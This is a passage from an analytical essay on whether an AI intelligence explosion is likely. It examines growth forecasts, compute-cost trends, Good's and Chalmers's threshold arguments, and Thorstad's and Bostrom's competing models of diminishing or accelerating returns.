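where N is the number of people and τ the number of years left until late 2026. The typical error was about 7 percent across two millennia. Under the formula, population doubles in about half the time remaining: from 1960 the next doubling takes some 34 years, the one after that 17, and so on. The authors gave the final date an uncertainty of only 5.5 years either way. As further support, they calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30.

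For decades the forecast seemed to hold. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead of the model in 1994, halfway between the paper and its final date. Actual population then quickly fell behind the forecast. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion. It also implies that population would be growing by 14 percent a year by 2020, when the actual rate was about 1 percent.

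The stated uncertainty of 5.5 years described how precisely the data fixed the date if the equation was right. It did not include the chance that the equation would stop being right. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that moving the date to about 2100 and adjusting the exponent also gives a reasonable fit, so the fit depends only weakly on the date.

This forecast relied on a mechanism as well as a fitted curve, so its failure is a warning to others besides Kurzweil. More people were supposed to produce better technology, which would then support more people. Technology did keep improving, but population growth slowed. Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they preferred to having more children. The second link in the loop therefore weakened even though the first still worked. Using a logistic curve does not easily solve this problem, as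 Modis's own ceiling of 1.75 trillion shows. A forecaster needs evidence that each link will hold at levels nobody has yet observed.

### Computing and AI costs in 2025 and 2026

Computing has not levelled off so far. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49 percent a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate corrects for inflation and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. An older Epoch AI survey lists a historical doubling time of 2.3 years for ordinary processors, so the recent pace is, if anything, somewhat faster. Modis predicted in 2012 that microchips were about to enter a lull of roughly two decades, which is hard to reconcile with performance per dollar tripling within three years.

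A threefold gain over twelve quarters can refute a claim that growth has already levelled off, but it cannot rule out a ceiling ten or a hundred times higher, for the reason given in the table above.

The total supply of computing is growing faster than chips are improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its update of 5 November 2026, reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year. If performance per dollar still improves by 49 percent a year, spending must rise by about 70 percent a year to account for the rest. More than half of the growth, measured in doublings, would then come from higher spending. Bloom and colleagues similarly found that Moore's law depended on a growing number of researchers. At 70 percent a year, spending grows about tenfold every four or five years.

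Training puts even more pressure on supply. According to the same dashboard, the computing used to train leading language models is growing fivefold a year, twice as fast as sales of new computing power. If both rates continued, training runs that started out needing 1 percent of the available supply would need all of it in less than seven years. The two rates can't both continue for long after that, so either training growth will have to slow or chip production will have to grow faster.

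The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compiled current and past prices for running models on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For leading models, the price of reaching a given score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. The study attributes the fall to cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and economic forces such as competition between suppliers. If chips contribute a factor of about 1.5 a year, based on Epoch AI's hardware figure, the other causes contribute a factor of roughly 3.4 to 6.7. The price of a given ability would then keep falling quickly for a while even if chips stopped improving. But the study also found that much of the progress at the top of the benchmarks came from running more expensive models. Spending on the newest abilities can therefore rise while the price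 of older ones falls, and only the falling price is a pure gain in efficiency.

### What a slowdown does to a date

Suppose some goal requires computing to become a thousand times cheaper, which takes about ten doublings of price-performance. At the present 1.7 years per doubling, computing reaches that price in 17 years. If each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the one before, it takes about 27 years. If price-performance levels off at 500 times its present value, computing never becomes cheap enough. Three years of chip prices are not enough to distinguish these cases, so a forecaster who extends the curve to name a year is also predicting, usually without saying so, that the money and research effort needed to sustain it will continue.

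The objection therefore most weakens Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045, which in its original form needed about forty more doublings after 2023 without a serious slowdown. It matters much less for his 2029 hardware target, which needs no further doublings if his lower estimate of the brain's capacity is correct.

Growth that levels off could do so above or below the point at which AI overtakes human researchers, so the objection doesn't show that AI never will. Allen and Greaves accept that a singularity might one day occur and dispute only that it is near. In a comment on Modis's chapter, Vinge says the critical question is what level of computation and software is sufficient for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. That can't be determined from an S-curve with an unknown ceiling. Modis also doubts that machines will overtake people for reasons that don't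 depend on the shape of any curve, including that machines would need bodies and a knowledge of biology that humans themselves lack. He expects computing power to end up at least 25 orders of magnitude below the 10⁵⁰ calculations per second that Kurzweil forecast, but that still allows up to 10²⁵, a million times Kurzweil's highest estimate for a human brain.

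## The threshold argument of Good and Chalmers

Levelling off is less of a problem for the threshold argument, because its premises don't include a growth curve. The argument does require that progress not stop below the threshold or be so slow that the threshold stays thousands of years away.

### Good's original argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

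This reasoning doesn't depend on how fast computers improve. Good finished his first draft in April 1963, two years before Gordon Moore published the observation now known as Moore's law. He refers to hardware trends only when he discusses dates. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

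Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), argues that the hardest step is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and only about a million of those years involved human forms. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but one with the baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby machine. Engineers could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

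In his 1962 essay, Good did expect work on AI to expand exponentially for about eight years, and he found it hard to see where the saturation point would be. He also considered a "ceiling" on machine intelligence. If there were one, he thought, machines would be extremely useful for jobs such as information retrieval, but any explosive progress in science would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. He thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling, but gave no calculation.

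Both of his dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. That counts against his estimates of cost and difficulty, but not against the conditional claim that such a machine, once built, could design a better one. The conditional claim is harder to test because it applies only once the machine exists.

In his 1965 paper, Good offers no evidence for one step of the argument, a claim about how ability rises with spending. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost.

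### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turns the step from human-level to superhuman machines into a premise of its own. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, by which he means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

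It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers attaches a loose time limit to each premise, with AI arriving within centuries and each later stage following within decades. He also adds "absent defeaters" to every line.

None of the argument's premises refers to a technological trend. Chalmers thought the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, so he considered hardware extrapolation a poor guide. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI, stated in their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* that they did not assume that Moore's law would continue or that technological trends would be exponential. The institute suspected that AI was primarily a software problem that would require new insight. Advocates had not always separated this argument from the one based on hardware trends. In 1996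 Yudkowsky used such trends to predict a singularity by 2021, but Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing both the date and the reasoning.

The time limits still matter. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because intelligence is rising anyway. IQ scores gain about three points a decade, an increase known as the Flynn effect, and cultural development adds more. Hanson argued that, given enough time, these gains would lead to the AI++ level by themselves. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers answered that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might reach the AI+ level but would fall far short of AI++. His conclusion is distinctive partly because it includes a time limit. Without any claim about pace, it would be a prediction that slow, ordinary progress might also fulfil.

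The exception for defeaters is one reason the argument survives the objection about levelling off, because it covers a likely cause of levelling off, a shortage of resources. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to build the next system or stop others from doing so. He also lists shortages of resources, although he admits that a shortage might instead mean that the capacity was never there. Such a shortage could end a trend like Moore's law. If it counts as a defeater, it could also postpone AI indefinitely without making any premise false.

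### The case for each premise

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to physical laws, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be an AI. The philosopher John Searle objects that an emulation might not have a mind, but Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, in that case, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes.

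The claim that people will be able to emulate the brain is also a claim about the pace of progress. In his reply to critics, Chalmers allows the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and one more for the body and its environment. He says these rough estimates are not science. They require continued progress, but not a constant doubling time.

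His second argument for the first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom answer that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Any beings able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved, even if it almost never does. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites a naive estimate that natural selection went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before producing humans, and adds that this selection effect could make the real figure almost arbitrarily higher. Octopuses provide some evidence against extreme luck because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Chalmers takes the evolutionary argument seriously but now gives it a secondary role.

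Human brains show that physics permits human-level intelligence, but not that it permits anything much higher, so the second premise needs a separate argument. Chalmers bases it on what he calls an extendible method, a way of producing AI that researchers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, since someone who used it to produce AI could soon improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Biological reproduction does not qualify, and neither does brain emulation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Brain emulation, the route that best supports his first premise, therefore gives little direct support to his second. He answers that emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large groups, would help researchers find an extendible method.

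A trend appears here, but only in the supporting argument. Chalmers expects AI+ within decades of AI because advances in technology soon make every computing product obsolete. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that nobody can extend a method without limit. Chalmers replied that the step from AI to AI+ needs only a small extension, from the level of an average human to just above that of the best one.

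The upper limit on intelligence could still lie in that small gap. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to such a limit. Good had considered that it might have, because a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, could be impossible to organise. He preferred explanations specific to human bodies. A larger head would make a person top-heavy, and the neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals. A computer can fill a building, so if those explanations are correct, the human level is not an upper limit for machines.

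To support the third premise, Chalmers imagines a series of AI systems, each designing the next. The first AI+ is better than its human makers at designing AI, so it can make a system better than any they could make, and that system can do the same. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means 100 times the starting level, 49 generations are enough. The argument assumes that every increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, and Thorstad disputes it. The time needed depends on the length of each generation, which Chalmers expects to be short because AI+ will run on hardware much faster than brains.

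A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Because training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers finds two possible flaws in this argument. Extending ordinary teacher training may never produce a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better. These flaws correspond to Chalmers's second and third premises. The form of Good's argument is therefore not enough to establish an explosion, and both premises need evidence specific to AI.

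### When different curves cross the threshold

Suppose AI's ability at AI research starts at 1 and the threshold is 100. The table shows how long several kinds of growth take to reach the threshold. Each logistic curve starts by doubling about every two years, like the exponential.

| Growth in ability | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 13.3 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 13.6 |
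| Logistic, ceiling 200 | 15.3 |
| Logistic, ceiling 110 | 20.2 |
| Linear, adding 2 a year | 49.5 |
| Logistic, ceiling 50 | never |

The logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 crosses the threshold of 100 only about four months after the exponential, because at that point it is only a tenth of the way to its ceiling. Proof that growth follows this S-curve would therefore hardly change the forecast. With a ceiling of 50, AI never crosses the threshold, even though after four years that curve is still close to the exponential, at 3.8 compared with 4.

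Exponential growth can take longer than linear growth to reach a given level. An exponential that doubles every ten years takes 66 years to reach 100, longer than the straight line in the table. Progress can even slow down from the beginning and still reach 100. If ability rises by 4 in the first year and each later gain is 3 percent smaller than the one before, it passes 100 in the forty-fifth year. If each gain is 5 percent smaller, ability approaches 81 and never reaches 100.

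Chalmers's first premise holds in every case where AI crosses the threshold, because each crossing takes less than a century. It would fail if AI improved in a straight line by 0.05 a year, because crossing would then take nearly two thousand years. The premise therefore assumes a minimum average pace, but a very low one compared with Kurzweil's curves.

### Whom AI has to surpass

The threshold for "surpasses humans at AI research" could be the ability of an average researcher, the best researcher or the whole research community. Good and Chalmers both compare a machine with the cleverest individual, but no individual builds an advanced AI system alone. A machine could therefore be more intelligent than anyone alive and still be worse at designing AI than the thousands of people who together built it.

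These thresholds would be far apart in a field of 10,000 researchers where the best person produces twenty times as much as the average one. If an average researcher's output is 100, the best researcher's is 2,000 and the whole field's is about 1,000,000. A single AI system again starts at 1.

| AI must match | Adding 2 a year | Doubling every two years | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
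| An average researcher (100) | 50 years | 13 years | 14 years |
| The best researcher (2,000) | 1,000 years | 22 years | never |
| The whole field (1,000,000) | 500,000 years | 40 years | never |

Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest delays the crossing by only 27 years under exponential growth, but makes the wait ten thousand times as long under linear growth. Anyone who says the exact definition of the threshold hardly matters is therefore assuming something close to exponential growth, unless there is another way to get from one researcher's output to a whole field's.

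Hanson's doubts about the intelligence explosion concern this gap between one system and everyone else. Yudkowsky attributes to him the view that any single AI would be insignificant beside an economy of more than seven billion people, though he notes that Hanson has not confirmed this. In the imaginary field above, one AI as good as the best researcher would add only 0.2 percent to total output. Most progress in AI would still come from the rest of the world, and growth would speed up gradually as machines took over more of the work. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson compares the alternative, in which one secret project outruns everybody, to a comic-book plot about a super-villain. He complains that advocates of this scenario often credit most progress to a few geniuses.

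But Yudkowsky reports that Hanson also predicted the world economy would eventually double every year or even every month. Hanson's objection therefore applies to an explosion inside one machine or laboratory. It is compatible with a very fast acceleration across the whole economy, in which many AI systems improve one another.

The AI researcher François Chollet also thinks the comparison with an individual is a mistake. Mind Matters (2018) quotes an essay in which he argues that billions of human brains have come and gone without any of them designing an intelligence greater than itself. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly any of those people tried and almost all of them lived before computers existed. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces a summary of the same essay that gives a better reason. Chollet holds that human intelligence resides largely in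 civilization, and that people's environment limits what they can do more than their brains do. If so, a machine with a better brain than any human's would not necessarily be better at building AI.

The main reply to both men is that engineers can copy an AI, unlike a researcher. Good expected machines to exchange information so closely that whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He saw this as an advantage over human committees, which have to use speech. Chalmers describes a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and suggests that hundreds of AI+ systems would do better still. In the imaginary field, 10,000 copies of an AI at the average researcher's level would match the whole community. With exponential growth, they could do so after 13 years instead of 40.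 Even if a ceiling of 1,000 kept every system below the best human, a little over a thousand copies near the ceiling would match the field's total output.

These calculations assume that output adds up across copies. Ten thousand identical systems may repeat one another's ideas, and some problems may need one exceptional researcher more than a crowd of average ones. The copies must also be affordable. If each costs $1 million a year to run, 10,000 of them cost $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay. At $1 billion each, they would cost $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world economy. The threshold argument does not require the price of computing to fall exponentially, but if the first human-level systems are very expensive, when AI can outwork the research community will depend on how quickly they become cheaper.

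### Partial automation

In the interview excerpt *François Chollet* (AI Podcast Clips), Chollet says that recursive self-improvement is real but typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Machines that do only some of the work of AI research would face this problem immediately.

Suppose that research is a series of tasks, each of which must be finished before the next begins, and that AI does some share of them in almost no time. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast, because only the other half still takes significant time. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. None of these percentages is an obvious threshold. An AI that did 90 percent of the work would speed up research tenfold but still couldn't do it without people.

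Good foresaw a period of this kind. He wrote that until an ultraintelligent machine exists, people and machines working closely together will perhaps achieve the best intellectual results, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He also observed that much of what takes imagination for an amateur chess player is routine for a master. The division of labour can therefore shift gradually, without machines acquiring imagination at any single moment.

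The induction in the third premise works even if there is no sharp border between AI+ and lesser systems, because Chalmers then starts the series with any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. But he still has to say what he is measuring. In a piece published by IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. Chollet objects in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days* that the argument relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

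Chalmers's paper defines the three levels, but the definitions assume a single scale of intelligence that covers every system. Chalmers concedes that many researchers reject such a scale, and that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore gives a second version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs only some ability that people can give machines to a greater degree than they have it themselves, and that helps its owner create systems with still more of it. His example is programming. This makes the threshold easier to define, since AI would have to surpass people only at that ability. It also narrows the conclusion, because an explosion in programming ability would spread to other abilities, such as science or diplomacy, only as far as they depend on programming or on the systems that good programmers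 can build.

Self-improvement might also take off before AI matches human researchers. Yudkowsky calls Good's condition sufficient but far more than necessary, since natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to do computer science. An AI could be less clever than human engineers but try many more designs and immediately use each improvement to find the next. His upper bound for the threshold is an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that explores computer science in more depth and breadth than human designers ever have. If that system couldn't build anything better than itself, humans couldn't either. His median guess is well below this bound, though he says the guess rests mostly on ignorance. He also takes seriously the possibility that weaker systems contribute almost nothing, just as mice would be hopeless at redesigning mice. People would then have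 to do nearly all the work until AI became competitive with human computer scientists.

If AI contributes to research before it surpasses anyone, growth before the threshold already includes some of the feedback that was supposed to start at it. Suppose AI's help doubles the pace of research once its ability reaches 50. In the linear example, AI takes 24.5 years to get from 1 to 50 and another 12.5 to get from 50 to 100, so it crosses the threshold after 37 years instead of 49.5. Progress in this case speeds up 12.5 years before AI meets Good's definition. For this reason, some researchers define the threshold by how strongly AI feeds back on AI research, rather than by comparing machines to people.

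## Thorstad's objection that the threshold argument assumes growth too

An AI that helps with AI research causes an explosion only if its gains keep producing further gains that are large enough. Chalmers assumes they will, based on the proportionality thesis that the ability to design AI rises at least in proportion to intelligence. Thorstad objects that this is a strong assumption about growth and that its defenders have given little reason to believe it. His paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) is mainly about what happens after machines approach the human level. He grants for the sake of argument that they may do so and that general intelligence is a coherent idea.

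### Exponential growth counted in generations

Suppose each AI system designs a successor that is better than itself by the same proportion g. If the first system has intelligence A₀, the system n generations later has

Aₙ = A₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

This is exponential growth, measured in generations rather than years. Gains of 10 percent per generation lead to a hundredfold rise in 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. Growth is also exponential in calendar time if every generation takes equally long, and faster than exponential if generations keep getting shorter. Chalmers's argument therefore assumes exponential growth after the threshold, though not before it.

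Chalmers describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent gain might allow only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … approaches 1.214, so no system in the series is more than about 21 percent better than the starting one.

Much milder declines also matter. Every series in this table begins with a gain of 10 percent.

| Each gain, compared with the one before | Generations to a hundredfold rise | Eventual total rise |
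|---|---|---|
| Equal | 49 | no limit |
| 1% smaller | 65 | 17,000 times |
| 2% smaller | 144 | 130 times |
| 3% smaller | never | 26 times |
| Half as large | never | 1.21 times |

If the first gain is 10 percent, the second is 9.8 percent, and later gains keep shrinking by the same proportion, intelligence eventually rises more than a hundredfold. It never does if the second gain is 9.7 percent. No existing test of intelligence could detect such a difference. Growth with no upper limit can also be far too slow. If the later gains are a half, a third and a quarter of the first, and so on, a hundredfold rise takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

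McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller increases can converge to a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his definitions exclude this, because each system in his series must exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. He is right but, as he acknowledges, this leaves open whether such a successor is always possible. He thinks the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it.

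Requiring each generation to improve by a fixed amount is weaker than requiring it to improve by a fixed proportion. A system that starts at 1 and gains 0.1 in every generation needs 990 generations to reach 100. To get there in twenty years, it would need a new generation about every week. If each generation improved by 10 percent instead, a new one every five months would be enough. Superintelligence would eventually arrive in either case, but Chalmers's claim that it would arrive soon depends on the kind of growth as well as on how long each generation takes.

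### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that rapid growth would last. He first argues that the claim is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. Exponential growth of 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to raise intelligence a thousandfold, so most models of an intelligence explosion assume faster, usually hyperbolic, growth, which must continue across many orders of magnitude.

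He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easiest fish first. American regulators approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in chip-making. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. He allows that machines would cope better than people with one of its causes, the amount a researcher has to know.

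These figures don't show that progress must slow once AI systems do the research, because the systems could become more numerous and more capable. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity hypothesis build falling research productivity into their models. The disagreement is over whether research effort will grow fast enough to offset the decline.

Thorstad also cites bottlenecks and physical constraints. One slow step can hold up the whole process of self-improvement. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad takes the expected end of Moore's law as a warning, although Epoch AI estimates that computing was still getting cheaper at the end of 2025. Physical limits exist, but they prevent an explosion only if they take effect early enough, and he doesn't estimate when they will.

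The remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found in a 2022 survey that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of underground oil reservoirs. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of computing power, as these linear gains suggest, then computing power must grow super-exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

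This is a good argument against inferring an intelligence explosion from Moore's law. It applies less directly to the proportionality thesis, which relates a designer's intelligence to the quality of its designs, because a better designer might find a better algorithm for the same chips.

### The example of Turing

Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He expects a 10 percent increase in ability to lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10 percent. He points to Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. Chalmers suggests that Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

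Thorstad replies that the example concerns only one moment in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. But the thesis has to hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Critics can accept that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall later.

Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Rewording the example in terms of design ability alone doesn't help, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and his own achievements suggest that he was much better at design than the average person. Chalmers himself listed a weak link between intelligence and design ability as one way the thesis could fail, but the Turing example gives no reason to think the link is strong.

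Ord's mathematics supports the complaint about local evidence, but it also applies to the critics. Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the whole relationship between ability and its rate of improvement. Without strong assumptions about that relationship, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. High returns in Turing's time are weak evidence of high returns later, and returns that are low for a while could still rise.

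### Bostrom's model

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes a stronger growth assumption than Chalmers does. In Bostrom's model,

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Bostrom supposes that optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant. To get hyperbolic growth, he also supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so a system twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

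The doubling time and the final date follow from a simple equation. In the first line of the table, human designers working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system starts out contributing as much effort as they do. The other two cases start at the same pace but use different assumptions about recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Intelligence after 18 months | Time to a thousandfold rise |
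|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | infinite | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 3 times | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 2.1 times | 2,100 years |

AI contributes to its own improvement in all three cases, so this contribution alone doesn't produce an explosion. Most of the difference between the cases comes from the assumption about recalcitrance.

Bostrom defends that assumption with history. He asks readers to suppose that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, about as fast as Moore's law combined with software progress. Constant effort could do this only if improvement kept getting easier. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant, since Bloom and colleagues found that it rose eighteenfold for chips. He adds that intelligence did not double whenever hardware did. If he is right, the historical record suggests rising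 recalcitrance, at least for hardware.

Bostrom also describes ways AI might become easier to improve. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it ran faster, train a system on a body of text as large as the Library of Congress, or buy more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such steps would help, but sees no reason to think they would help enough or for long enough. Bostrom concedes that improvements to emulation may soon bring diminishing returns. He also suggests that a single software insight might produce superintelligence in one leap. Thorstad replies that this is possible, but that Bostrom gives no evidence for it.

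### Limited and weaker claims

Chalmers had anticipated some of these objections by limiting his claim. He needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for one class of AI systems and one size of gain, over a limited number of generations, such as 100. Gains that start at 10 percent and shrink by 1 percent each time still produce a hundredfold rise within 100 generations. If they shrink by 2 percent each time, the total rise is 68-fold. Larger gains would need less time, since seven doublings are enough for a hundredfold rise.

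The restriction makes the thesis easier to believe because growth no longer has to continue indefinitely. But it provides no evidence that growth would last even that long, and the Turing example covers only one generation. Chalmers also argues that even if returns diminish, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

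The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, answer the recent critics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They say the singularity hypothesis predicts a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, and distinguish a weak version from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, but has much better arguments for it and faces less convincing objections. They also defend strong growth assumptions with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model.

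Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times as fast. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace, even if the growth curve kept its shape. This would not be a singularity by Thorstad's definition, which requires sustained acceleration. Most of his objections are weaker against this scenario because they concern growth across many orders of magnitude. Bottlenecks remain a problem, since one slow step could prevent even a tenfold speed-up.

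Defending only a weak version means giving up part of the original claim. The abstract of a talk titled *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* gives up the most extreme scenarios, calling them highly improbable, but says it is credible that self-improvement could soon change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad separates the hypothesis he rejects from weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

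A forum discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity* raised a further assumption, that the number of AI researchers grows in direct proportion to effective computing power (computing power adjusted for software efficiency). One reader objected that exponential increases in computing bring only linear gains in accuracy, and that identical copies lack the different ideas and backgrounds of human colleagues. Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel. He gave the example of copying a talented researcher called Ava. A company that keeps hiring engineers has to accept weaker candidates, but each copy would be as good as Ava and could learn new skills. The reader agreed that a few copies would add output roughly in proportion, but expected a company of only Avas to suffer from groupthink. If the reader is right, optimization power could rise much more slowly than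 the number of AI systems.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion, and says that until they meet it, everyone should consider an explosion unlikely. Chalmers divides the burden between opponents, who should identify the step that fails, and proponents, who should show that no such obstacle exists. Thorstad does what Chalmers asks of opponents by naming an obstacle, diminishing returns, and giving examples of it.

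Stronger claims need more evidence. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that an explosion is far from inevitable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists among his objections the question of why the human level should be a critical point. A reasonable doubt like this refutes Good's "unquestionably", but it can't show that an explosion is improbable. Chalmers claims only that there is a prima facie case for an explosion, and he admits that he has no conclusive argument that machines can far surpass people.

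Thorstad's evidence supports his conclusion that nobody should place substantial confidence in the hypothesis at present, but not his stronger claim that its falsity should be uncontroversial. His examples make falling returns plausible, but they don't establish how fast returns to AI research would fall, and small differences in that rate can determine whether the result is a hundredfold rise or a much smaller one.

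An explosion could be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. Chalmers says that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. Someone could accept Thorstad's low estimate and still agree with Chalmers.

### The choice of scale

A claim that intelligence rises by 10 percent per generation requires a numerical scale, and whether the gains are proportionate can depend on the scale chosen. Suppose a series of AI systems starts at an intelligence of 10 and gains 10 percent in each of 49 generations, ending just above 1,000. If the same systems are measured by the base-10 logarithm of that number, the score starts at 1, rises by 0.041 each generation and ends near 3. The gains are then no longer proportionate, because they shrink from 4.1 percent in the first generation to 1.4 percent in the last.

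Ord points out that agreement on which systems are more intelligent wouldn't solve this problem, because a ranking doesn't determine how far apart the systems are. In chess, for example, steady gains in Elo points are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad counts chess among his examples of linear progress, and challenges his opponents to name a measure on which performance has grown exponentially. The odds of winning are such a measure. But Thorstad also demands that his opponents explain why a rise on the chosen measure should bring a proportionate rise in the ability to design AI, and citing the odds of winning doesn't explain that.

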